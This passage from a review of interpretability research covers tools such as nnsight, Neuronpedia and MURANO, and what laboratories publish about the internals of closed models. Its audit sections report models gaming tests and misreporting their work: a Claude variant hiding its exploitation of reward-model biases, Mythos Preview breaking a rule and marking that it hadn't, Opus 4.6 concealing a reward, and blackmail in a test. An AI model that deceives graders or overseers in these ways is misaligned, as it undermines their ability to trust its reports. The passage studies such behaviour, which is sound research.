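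In nnsight, a researcher writes an experiment inside a marked block of Python. The library first collects the lines into an intervention graph instead of running them one at a time. The graph lists the activations to read, the calculations to do with them and the values to write back. Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024) designed it to separate the experiment from the machine that runs the model. A student can therefore develop a method on a small model on a laptop, then run the same code on a large model hosted elsewhere.

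The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that receives these graphs. A team at Northeastern University runs it on computers at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service keeps large open-weight models loaded so that many people can share one copy, each sending jobs that may take a fraction of a second. A browser tool called Workbench lets people run some experiments without writing code.

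The largest model that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues discuss is Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per parameter plus the usual 20% extra, it needs 972 GB of memory, or 13 H100 GPUs, which cost about $325,000. A single research group would leave such a machine idle most of the time, so it makes sense to share one.

NDIF gives researchers remote access to model internals, which developers of closed models don't provide, but only for open-weight models that its team has chosen to load. It offers computing time only to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can use nnsight but have to find their own hardware. The same design could in principle serve a closed model, with the developer running outsiders' graphs on its own machines. The developer would then have to limit how many activations it released because, as Bucknall and Trager warned, enough of them would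 reveal the weights.

Neither TransformerLens nor nnsight was built mainly for speed, which matters more as models grow. *vLLM-Lens*, published from a UK government code repository in 2026, adds activation reading and steering to the model-serving program vLLM. Its developers had found that existing tools could not run the largest open models or ran them too slowly. In one benchmark, which involved generating 1,000 replies from a 30-billion-parameter model while saving one layer's residual stream, their tool was 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens and 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight. However, they had tuned their tool for the cluster used in the test, and they say that a forthcoming version of nnsight closes the gap on a single GPU. More usefully, they tested three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a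 half minutes on 16 H100s. In exchange for speed, the tool gives access only to the residual stream.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Researchers can get a model's activations with TransformerLens or nnsight, then use SAELens to download a released SAE and turn those activations into latents, or to train a new SAE. SAELens can also train SAEs on synthetic data, which is useful for testing them because the correct features are known. David Chanin develops the library for Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*).

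Neuronpedia is a website for looking up, testing and steering latents. In October 2026 it listed 40 models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and let users search more than 50 million latents and other directions. It hosts most of the large dictionary suites, including Google's and Alibaba's, and can draw attribution graphs with Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing tool.

Every latent has a page with its own web address. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* takes as its example latent 650 of an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which seems to respond to measurements. A page of this kind shows:

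- the passages on which the latent was most active
- the tokens whose logits it raises and lowers most
- its density, meaning the share of tokens on which it is active
- a short explanation, usually written by a language model, sometimes with a score out of 100
- a box where visitors can type their own text and see whether the latent responds

Most people read a latent's explanation first, though it is the part most likely to be wrong. One Gemma 3 latent is labelled "documentation links and related topics", and the tokens it promotes fit that label, including "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". Another latent, which GPT-4o-mini labelled as descriptions of user interfaces, mostly promotes "typical", "example" and "sample", along with translations of "example". Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.041% for this latent and a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. If the density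 comes from that sample, the latent was active on about 1,300 of 3.1 million tokens, and the label is based on only a handful of those.

The mismatch may come from the older labelling method, which relies on passages alone. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a newer method that also shows the labelling model the tokens a latent promotes and the tokens that come right after its strongest activations. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, gives the example of a latent that activates before the number 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers" with the older method, while the newer method produced "say 8". The newer method asks for shorter answers and relies more on lists of tokens than on whole passages, so it may miss patterns that span longer text. It can also go wrong, as when Neuronpedia displayed the labelling model's unfinished notes as the explanation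 for a Gemma 3 latent. Lin and Chanin acknowledge that automatic labelling depends on choices made by feel, such as how to word the prompt and which data to include.

Visitors can also steer a model by selecting latents and setting a strength, then compare the steered reply with the ordinary one. They can fix the random seed and the temperature, which controls how varied the model's wording is. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) states that other people can see a steering result only if the user shares its link. The link loads the stored result of one run without running the model again, so a sceptical reader still has to repeat the steering with other prompts and seeds.

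Interactive platforms make some claims in interpretability unusually easy to check. Someone who doubts that latent 650 responds to measurements can type in a sentence about a two-metre table and see which words activate the latent, without code or a GPU. This tests the latent's label but not the dictionary it belongs to, because the latent's page doesn't show whether it depends on the training seed.

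Researchers who need more than the website can use its programming interface, which was receiving 100,000 calls a day by June 2025, or download its data in bulk. They can also run a private copy, because Decode published the code in March 2025. One reason for publishing it, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), was that joint projects had been waiting on the site's few engineers.

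### MURANO and reproducible pipelines

A typical study uses several of these tools in turn, each with its own names and file formats. In *MURANO*, an August 2026 paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues try to simplify this by turning a study into a list of steps. These steps might load prompts, record activations, find the important components, change them and measure the effect. Each step declares which results it needs and which it produces, and the program checks that the inputs exist before running it. Components have standard addresses, so a step that finds an attention head can pass its address to a step that disables it.

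The Darmstadt group tested MURANO by repeating two published studies. The first was Redwood Research's study of a circuit in GPT-2 small. MURANO identified the same three heads as the strongest name movers and the same two as the strongest heads working against the right name. Some details did not replicate. The original study described heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but patching these heads had the expected effect on only two of the three name movers. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages barely changed the logit difference (3.484 before and 3.520 after), so this test gave no evidence that the model needs them.

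The second was a 2024 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found a direction in Llama 2 13B that separates true statements from false ones. In MURANO, adding this direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false, compared with 85% in the original. Subtracting it from true statements gave 98%, compared with 97%. The accuracy of probes for truth differed more, by up to 10.5 percentage points.

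These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The MURANO group also built a steering demonstration with a Gemma Scope latent for California. At a high enough strength, steering made Gemma 2 2B repeat "California" or "Sacramento" whatever the question. The group's code counts show that MURANO's versions are shorter, with 17 statements for the GPT-2 sweep against 35 in nnsight, but the group says these counts don't measure usability or reproducibility. Nobody has yet shown that studies done with MURANO are easier for others to repeat.

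MURANO also shows how much the tools depend on each other. It reads activations through nnterp, which runs on nnsight, which runs on Hugging Face's Transformers, and it gets its SAEs from SAELens. A change to Transformers can break nnsight, nnterp and MURANO.

### Who maintains the tools and who pays

| Tool | Who maintains it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | One main maintainer and outside contributors | Donations, including from Nanda |
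| nnsight and NDIF | A director, four other professors and four staff at Northeastern | $9 million from the US National Science Foundation |
| SAELens and Neuronpedia | Decode Research, mainly Lin and Chanin | Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund and others |
| MURANO | A university group in Darmstadt | German federal and state research funds |

Public money pays for NDIF (Northeastern University, 2024), and private donors pay for most of the other tools. TransformerLens is the most vulnerable to a loss of funding. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated with the open-source tools available to outsiders, and he later handed it on. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then its maintainer, appealed for bridge funding on Manifund, a website where donors back small projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work on what became version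 3.0 and $3,000 for a junior colleague. His overall goal was $30,000, to keep the library going for the rest of the year. That was a third of one percent of NDIF's grant, though the grant supports a computing service as well as software.

A supporter of the appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that depend on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. Nanda paid for the first two months and disclosed that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had enough money to work full-time until the end of the year. He then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had begun contributing the previous autumn, became the main maintainer in February 2026.

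The handover went well, and version 3.0 came out two months later. But one person's departure could have stalled a library that hundreds of projects use, and far more people use it than fund it. Neuronpedia has a similar weakness. As of January 2025 it had no plans to make money, so its servers and engineers depend on grants. Anthropic is one of the grant-makers, and five of the nine releases that the site featured in October 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. That work may well deserve the attention, but Anthropic is helping to pay for one of the main tools of outsiders who want to study it.

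### Comparable results, or research that follows the tools

The strongest argument for shared tools is that they make it easier to start doing interpretability research. Callum McDougall credits TransformerLens with making possible ARENA, a training course through which many people enter the field. He was endorsing a funding appeal, but the code above supports his claim, since a newcomer can run in an afternoon an experiment that once required custom code. Shared software also helps keep old results usable, as TransformerLens did for the team that repeated the "competition of mechanisms" study.

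Shared tools do not guarantee comparable results. Two groups can use the same library and get different activations because of one setting, and the MURANO group's probes differed noticeably from published ones on the same model. If everyone uses one library, a bug in it affects every paper, and a replication that uses the same library will repeat the error. Having several competing tools guards against this because their outputs can be compared. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia checked its new engine against other libraries on more than 50 models and found wrong outputs in some of those libraries.

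However, researchers may study whatever the tools support, and there is some evidence of this. TransformerLens 2 handled about 200 models, and requests for others accumulated. When Neuronpedia introduced attribution graphs in 2025, users could generate them for only one model, Gemma 2 2B, and by June they had made almost 5,000. Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia in October 2026, counting base and chat versions separately, 18 were Gemma and 12 were Qwen. Pythia and OLMo, the families with public checkpoints, together accounted for three.

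It is unclear from these counts whether tool support made models popular or followed their popularity. Tool makers add the models people ask for, and Neuronpedia has many Gemma pages because Google released dictionaries for Gemma. Researchers also have other reasons to use small, familiar models. Tools more clearly influence the choice of large models, which take a lot of engineering to study without a supported tool. The *vLLM-Lens* developers mention research that found signs that two open models, with roughly 750 billion and a trillion parameters, recognised and gamed their tests. The research didn't find these signs in smaller models, so researchers limited to tools for small models would have missed the behaviour.

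Researchers have recently become less limited by which models their tools support. TransformerLens 3.0 and nnterp made new architectures easier to add, and Larson is working on a tool that has Claude draft the adapters. Lin also used AI assistance to build Neuronpedia's engine. Model size is a harder limit to overcome. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified a fast inference server to collect activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in one overnight run. A university group that lacks either engineers who can do this or 16 H100s can study a model of that size only if a service like NDIF decides to host it.

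## What laboratories publish about closed models and what outsiders can check

Most of what outside researchers know about the internals of closed models comes from the companies that own them, and Anthropic has published the most. A laboratory typically describes what it found and how, and releases code or a demonstration that runs on an open-weight model. It keeps the closed model's weights, activations and dictionaries private. Outsiders can often repeat the procedure on another model, but not the original experiment.

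### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May 2024 Anthropic reported training SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models, and finding latents for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For a short time the public could chat with a version of Sonnet in which Anthropic had raised this latent's activation, and it mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. In June OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Anthropic did not release its SAEs, while OpenAI released training code, SAEs for GPT-2 small and a web page for browsing some of GPT-4's latents.

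Anthropic warned that the set of features it had found was incomplete and that it had no rigorous way to test whether they captured Claude 3 Sonnet's computations. FeedBagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* repeats this caveat. Outsiders couldn't investigate either problem in Claude, but they could apply the method to models whose weights they had, as the makers of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen suites did.

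### Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary lists concepts but doesn't show how they lead to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for that. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method has four steps:

1. *Build a replacement model.* The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder and substitute its reconstructions for the model's MLPs.
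2. *Correct it for one prompt.* With the reconstruction errors added back and the attention patterns fixed, it becomes a local replacement model, which gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
3. *Draw the attribution graph.* The nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest output tokens. An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. The researchers remove nodes with little influence and group similar latents by hand.
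4. *Test it on the real model.* They suppress or add a group of latents in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns, along with the model's rescaling steps, makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear. The strength of an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

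where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. Suppose a latent for words ending in "-abbit" is active at 2.0 and has a weight of 1.5 on a latent for "rabbit". It contributes 3.0. If another latent contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.8, the "rabbit" latent receives 5.0 in total. The graph leaves 16% of that unexplained, since an error node has no label.

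The best-known case is a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write this by looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found that latents for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The line ended in "habit" when they suppressed these latents, and in "green" when they added a latent for "green". This is good evidence of planning, because an intervention before the line began changed its last word.

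Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. They were candid about this rate, which is respectable for a new method. But readers can't see the graphs for the other prompts or judge whether some of them pointed to a different conclusion. Anthropic published interactive versions of the successful graphs but did not release Haiku's transcoder. Anyone with an API account could confirm that Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, but it would have done so whether or not the published explanation is right.

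### The open tool and a test on GPT-2 small

In May 2025, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, working with Decode Research, released an open-source library that generates attribution graphs for open-weight models. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which already had public transcoders.

The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method itself in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is any number above 11. The task is a good test because Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already worked out part of the mechanism in 2023. They found that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

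Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 latents for each of the 12 layers. Its replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%, consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire wrote its own version of the code that builds and prunes the graph, and used Anthropic's public software only to display it.

The graph showed most of the influence flowing from the last digits of "1711" to the end of the prompt, as expected. Several of the most influential latents favoured larger numbers, and one also responded to a later date in Roman numerals. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones and was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Hanna and colleagues had not reported anything like it in their analysis.

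Other results fitted the known mechanism less well. Some of the strongest latents promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, so they would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. One affected the output only when the starting year was 11. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs, yet it ranked 14th of 137 in influence on one of the likely answers. Goodfire suggests that choosing latents from a single prompt may have let in some irrelevant ones, and that scoring each latent separately ignores how they interact. The test shows that circuit tracing can find relevant parts of a known mechanism without the laborious experiments of the original study, though the results are messier. The test used a 2019 model, so it is no evidence about how Haiku writes couplets.

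### Natural language autoencoders

People need training to interpret latents and attribution graphs. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns an activation into ordinary sentences. The method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), starts with three copies of a model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it in under 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the description alone.

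Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction comes close to the original. If $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached reconstruction scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce.

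A description can get a high value on this score without being true or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the descriptions would start out readable. They then checked whether the two copies had developed a private code and found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

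Invented details were a bigger problem. One description of the couplet prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about specific details, and claims were more reliable when they appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims about the text hardly changed during training. Anyone can catch these errors by reading the prompt, but the prompt can't show whether a claim about what the model was representing is true, so false claims of that kind look just like true ones.

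Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Still, this is evidence of planning from a second method on a second Claude model, which makes it less likely that the circuit-tracing result was a fluke.

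#### The auditing game

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help to uncover a hidden motive. They used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of the biases while concealing why. An AI agent then had to discover, by questioning the variant, that it was exploiting biases it had learned about in training.

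Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded in 12% to 15% of audit attempts, even without access to the variant's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The rate with an NLA is low for an audit, but it is at least four times the rate without one.

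The result depended on choices that a critic would want to vary. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but didn't connect them to reward models, while those trained on a layer just before the midpoint did. The researchers knew where to look from an earlier study, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not. Agents that could search the part of the training data containing the made-up documents did well without the NLA, and adding it didn't improve their results. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports, using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its judgments matched theirs on 22 examples.

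#### What outsiders received

Anthropic released the training code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration. A comment under a forum post, instagraham's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. These releases matter because training an NLA is expensive. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or

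$$16 \times 36 = 576\ \text{chip-hours},$$

and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Reading with an NLA is slow too, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one over every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

They also mention that another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related method while they were working on theirs. This is some evidence for the idea, but it doesn't confirm any particular reading of Claude.

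### A global workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Two months later Anthropic published a much cheaper way to read activations, along with a bolder claim. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for words that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would alter the final residual stream at that token and later ones, $t' \geq t$. It averages the answer over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

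$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The researcher then reads the highest-scoring tokens.

The averaging is meant to remove effects that occur only in particular contexts. Suppose pushing an activation in one direction raises the score of "rabbit" by 3, 2 and 4 in three prompts, for an average of 3. Pushing it in another direction raises the score by 6 in the first prompt and lowers it by 3 in each of the others, for an average of 0. Only the first direction generally makes the model more likely to output "rabbit", and only that direction appears in the lens.

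Each word has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that a few of these directions can add up to. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. Anthropic claims it works like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many otherwise separate processes can use.

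The evidence comes mostly from replacing one word's direction with another's. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider" midway through the calculation, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changes the answers to separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency, so all four seem to rely on the same representation.

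When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space as it processed a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. After the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is strong evidence that Claude uses these directions for some tasks but not others.

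#### The replication on Qwen

Anthropic released code for the core methods, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, includes a small example on an open model. The fullest outside test appeared alongside the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). There Anthropic published comments it had invited from neuroscientists, philosophers and Nanda, who now leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used an advance draft to try the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B.

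| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a word changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Similar layers group into distinct bands | Roughly similar, less clean |
| The model holds a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Finding associated concepts | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
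| Multi-step factual recall | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The recall result is ambiguous. If a model stores "France" and "Paris" in similar directions, swapping France for another country also partly swaps the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model reasoned in two steps. Anthropic had checked for this in Claude and found that, in the relevant layers, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer. Nanda thinks the Qwen questions may have been too easy. He suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model could explain the two outright failures.

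Nanda was persuaded, mainly by Anthropic's own experiments, that Claude has some kind of store of intermediate results. He was less sure about its finer details, which he suspects may not generalise to other models, and took no position on the comparison with a global workspace. He expects the lens to be useful for generating ideas about strange behaviour but unreliable for confirming them. In the Qwen work, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readout when the model processed ambiguous sentences, and steering against them made it worse at recognising puns and rhymes. Anthropic's paper doesn't describe this finding, which Nanda calls preliminary.

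The lens was easy to copy. Computing it takes one backward pass for each prompt and each dimension of the residual stream. For a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 prompts would take about 5.4 million passes, but Anthropic's tests showed that ten prompts work almost as well. Nanda's team used 25, which would take 134,400 passes at that width. The team also made a rough version for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 chips. A coding agent with a copy of the paper did much of the work, although Nanda recommends checking its output.

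### Interpretability in system cards

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Some system cards now include interpretability results, such as Anthropic's probe for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was registering a situation as a test. Developers usually publish these results without any tool that outsiders could use on the model.

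Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several results from Anthropic's pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In one, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script but used one anyway, and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions at that point mentioned misleading a presumed grader, although the model wrote nothing of the kind.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92.

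The strongest case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions identified the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply, and before the prompt gave any good reason to. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, then searched the data and found such examples. The method deserves more credit for this than for producing plausible descriptions, because it led to a previously unknown cause that the researchers could check. Outsiders can't repeat the check because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data.

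Anthropic also tried to measure how often Claude represents a situation as a test without saying so. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Claude never said it suspected a test, but Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of cases. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. This gap between tests and real use is the most convincing evidence. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged, which gives further support.

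The percentages themselves are softer. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each reply, had an NLA describe the activation at each one, and counted the whole transcript if a grader flagged any of the 50. If flags at different tokens were independent, which is only roughly plausible, a flag on 0.6% of tokens would be enough to produce the SWE-bench figure:

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.26.$$

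With 10 tokens per transcript, the same rate would give about 6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and advise using the numbers only to compare tests. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

Outsiders can sometimes check the behaviour in such a report, even if they can't check its cause. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common. The researchers report that the experiment appears not to replicate on the public API, and that the result changes with small details such as the size of the stated reward. Outsiders who tried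 the prompt would have seen different behaviour from what the internal analysis set out to explain.

Laboratories can also publish a method well after the results it produced. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, but did not publish the method until May. Willison (2026) reported the release of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 10 November 2026, and none of these studies covers either one.

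### Testing a method and testing a claim

Goodfire's and Nanda's experiments test whether a method works, not what a laboratory found when it applied the method to a closed model. If the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps in Qwen, it is more believable that the lens found them in Claude. But outsiders still have to take the laboratory's word for specific claims about Claude, such as that it represented "spider" on that prompt or that the published examples are typical.

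| Work on a closed model | What the laboratory released | What outsiders have tested |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet | Description and a temporary demonstration | The same kind of SAE on open models |
| SAE for GPT-4 | Code, SAEs for GPT-2 small, some latents to browse | The same kind of SAE on open models |
| Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Description, interactive graphs, later an open tool | The method on GPT-2 small and other open models |
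| NLAs for Claude models | Code, NLAs for open models | Chalnev's similar method |
| Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code and a demonstration on open models | The main experiments on Qwen |
| Audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Selected examples and rates | Nothing inside the models |

The first reason to accept Anthropic's word is how much it publishes. It describes its methods in enough detail for competitors to rebuild them, and Nanda's team did so from a draft. It also publishes results that count against its own products and tools, including that its model cheated on a training task and that its NLAs invent details. Sonnet 4.5 never attempts blackmail in one well-known test, but it sometimes did when researchers removed representations such as "fake" and "fictional". A company trying to mislead the public would probably have chosen more flattering results.

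Several methods have also given consistent results on the same model. NLAs and attribution graphs both traced the calculator answer to an early calculation, and the training data confirmed the explanation for the Russian replies. Nanda, who works for a competitor and has no obvious reason to be generous, accepts the central claim about Claude. He wants to try the lens on Google's Gemini models, which would add evidence from a second company, though again about a closed model. The evidence from Claude is arguably sufficient for someone who wants to know whether language models plan rhymes or hold intermediate results, because it is detailed and outsiders can look for the same thing in models they control.

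Replicating a result on an open-weight model helps least when the question is about one particular closed model. Someone deciding whether to trust Opus 4.6 needs to know how often that model represents a situation as a test, which a replication on Qwen can't show. The answer depends on the layer, the number of tokens sampled and the grader, and only Anthropic can vary them. In the auditing game, using a different layer was enough to hide the finding, so a laboratory can choose these settings in good faith and still get a misleading number.

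Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when one organisation runs them all and picks the cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Nanda suggests that removing "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail experiment might simply have made Claude less likely to write those words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. An outsider with access could test that explanation in Claude.

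The history of SAEs is a strong reason for independent tests. Outside researchers found the unstable latents and unreliable labels by working on Llama and Pythia, where they could train second dictionaries and control models. Both problems would have been hard to see in a list of striking examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how badly they affected the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

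On balance, published work on closed models is good evidence that a mechanism exists and a good source of methods. It is weaker evidence of how often the mechanism operates, and weaker still as reassurance about a particular product, because both depend on analytical choices and unpublished cases that outsiders can't examine. Replication on open models reduces doubts about the tool, but not about those choices and cases.

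Laboratories can give outsiders a limited role in studying a closed model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the global workspace theory, exchanged questions with Lindsey while Anthropic was still writing the paper. They asked whether the J-space takes up one interpretation abruptly, as conscious perception seems to. Anthropic added an analysis in which ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in the early layers, then quickly resolved into one possibility in later ones. Dehaene and colleagues also asked what happens when Claude has to do two things at once, and new tests showed a moderate drop in performance. The two neuroscientists never used the model themselves, and Anthropic ran the analyses and reported the results. But they helped choose the questions, which made it harder for the company to publish only the experiments it had expected to work.

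## Whether findings on open models hold for frontier models

Few outside researchers can ask a laboratory to run new experiments on its closed model, as Dehaene and Naccache did. Most study an open-weight model instead and hope their findings also hold for stronger closed models. Whether they do depends on the finding and on what people mean by "hold".

### What it means for a finding to transfer

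A finding transfers if it holds in a model other than the one where researchers first established it. People use "transfer" for three different claims: that the second model shows the same behaviour, that it produces the behaviour by the same kind of mechanism, or that the same tool works on it. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

Nanda's team tried a test on Qwen 3.6 27B similar to Anthropic's experiment with the Jacobian lens and the word "spider". The lens transferred fairly well, since the team could use it to read and swap concepts across languages in Qwen too. Qwen can also answer questions that take two steps, but the team couldn't show that it goes through the intermediate step, because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping that step. Qwen may have learned the easier questions as single facts. The experiment also can't rule out that Qwen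 does reason in two steps and the lens reads the intermediate step badly.

"The same kind of mechanism" is itself ambiguous. Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that mechanisms in two models can correspond in five ways:

- *Functional:* some component in each model does the same job.
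- *Developmental:* the components appear at a similar point in training.
- *Positional:* they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Relational:* they work with other components in the same way.
- *Configurational:* they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

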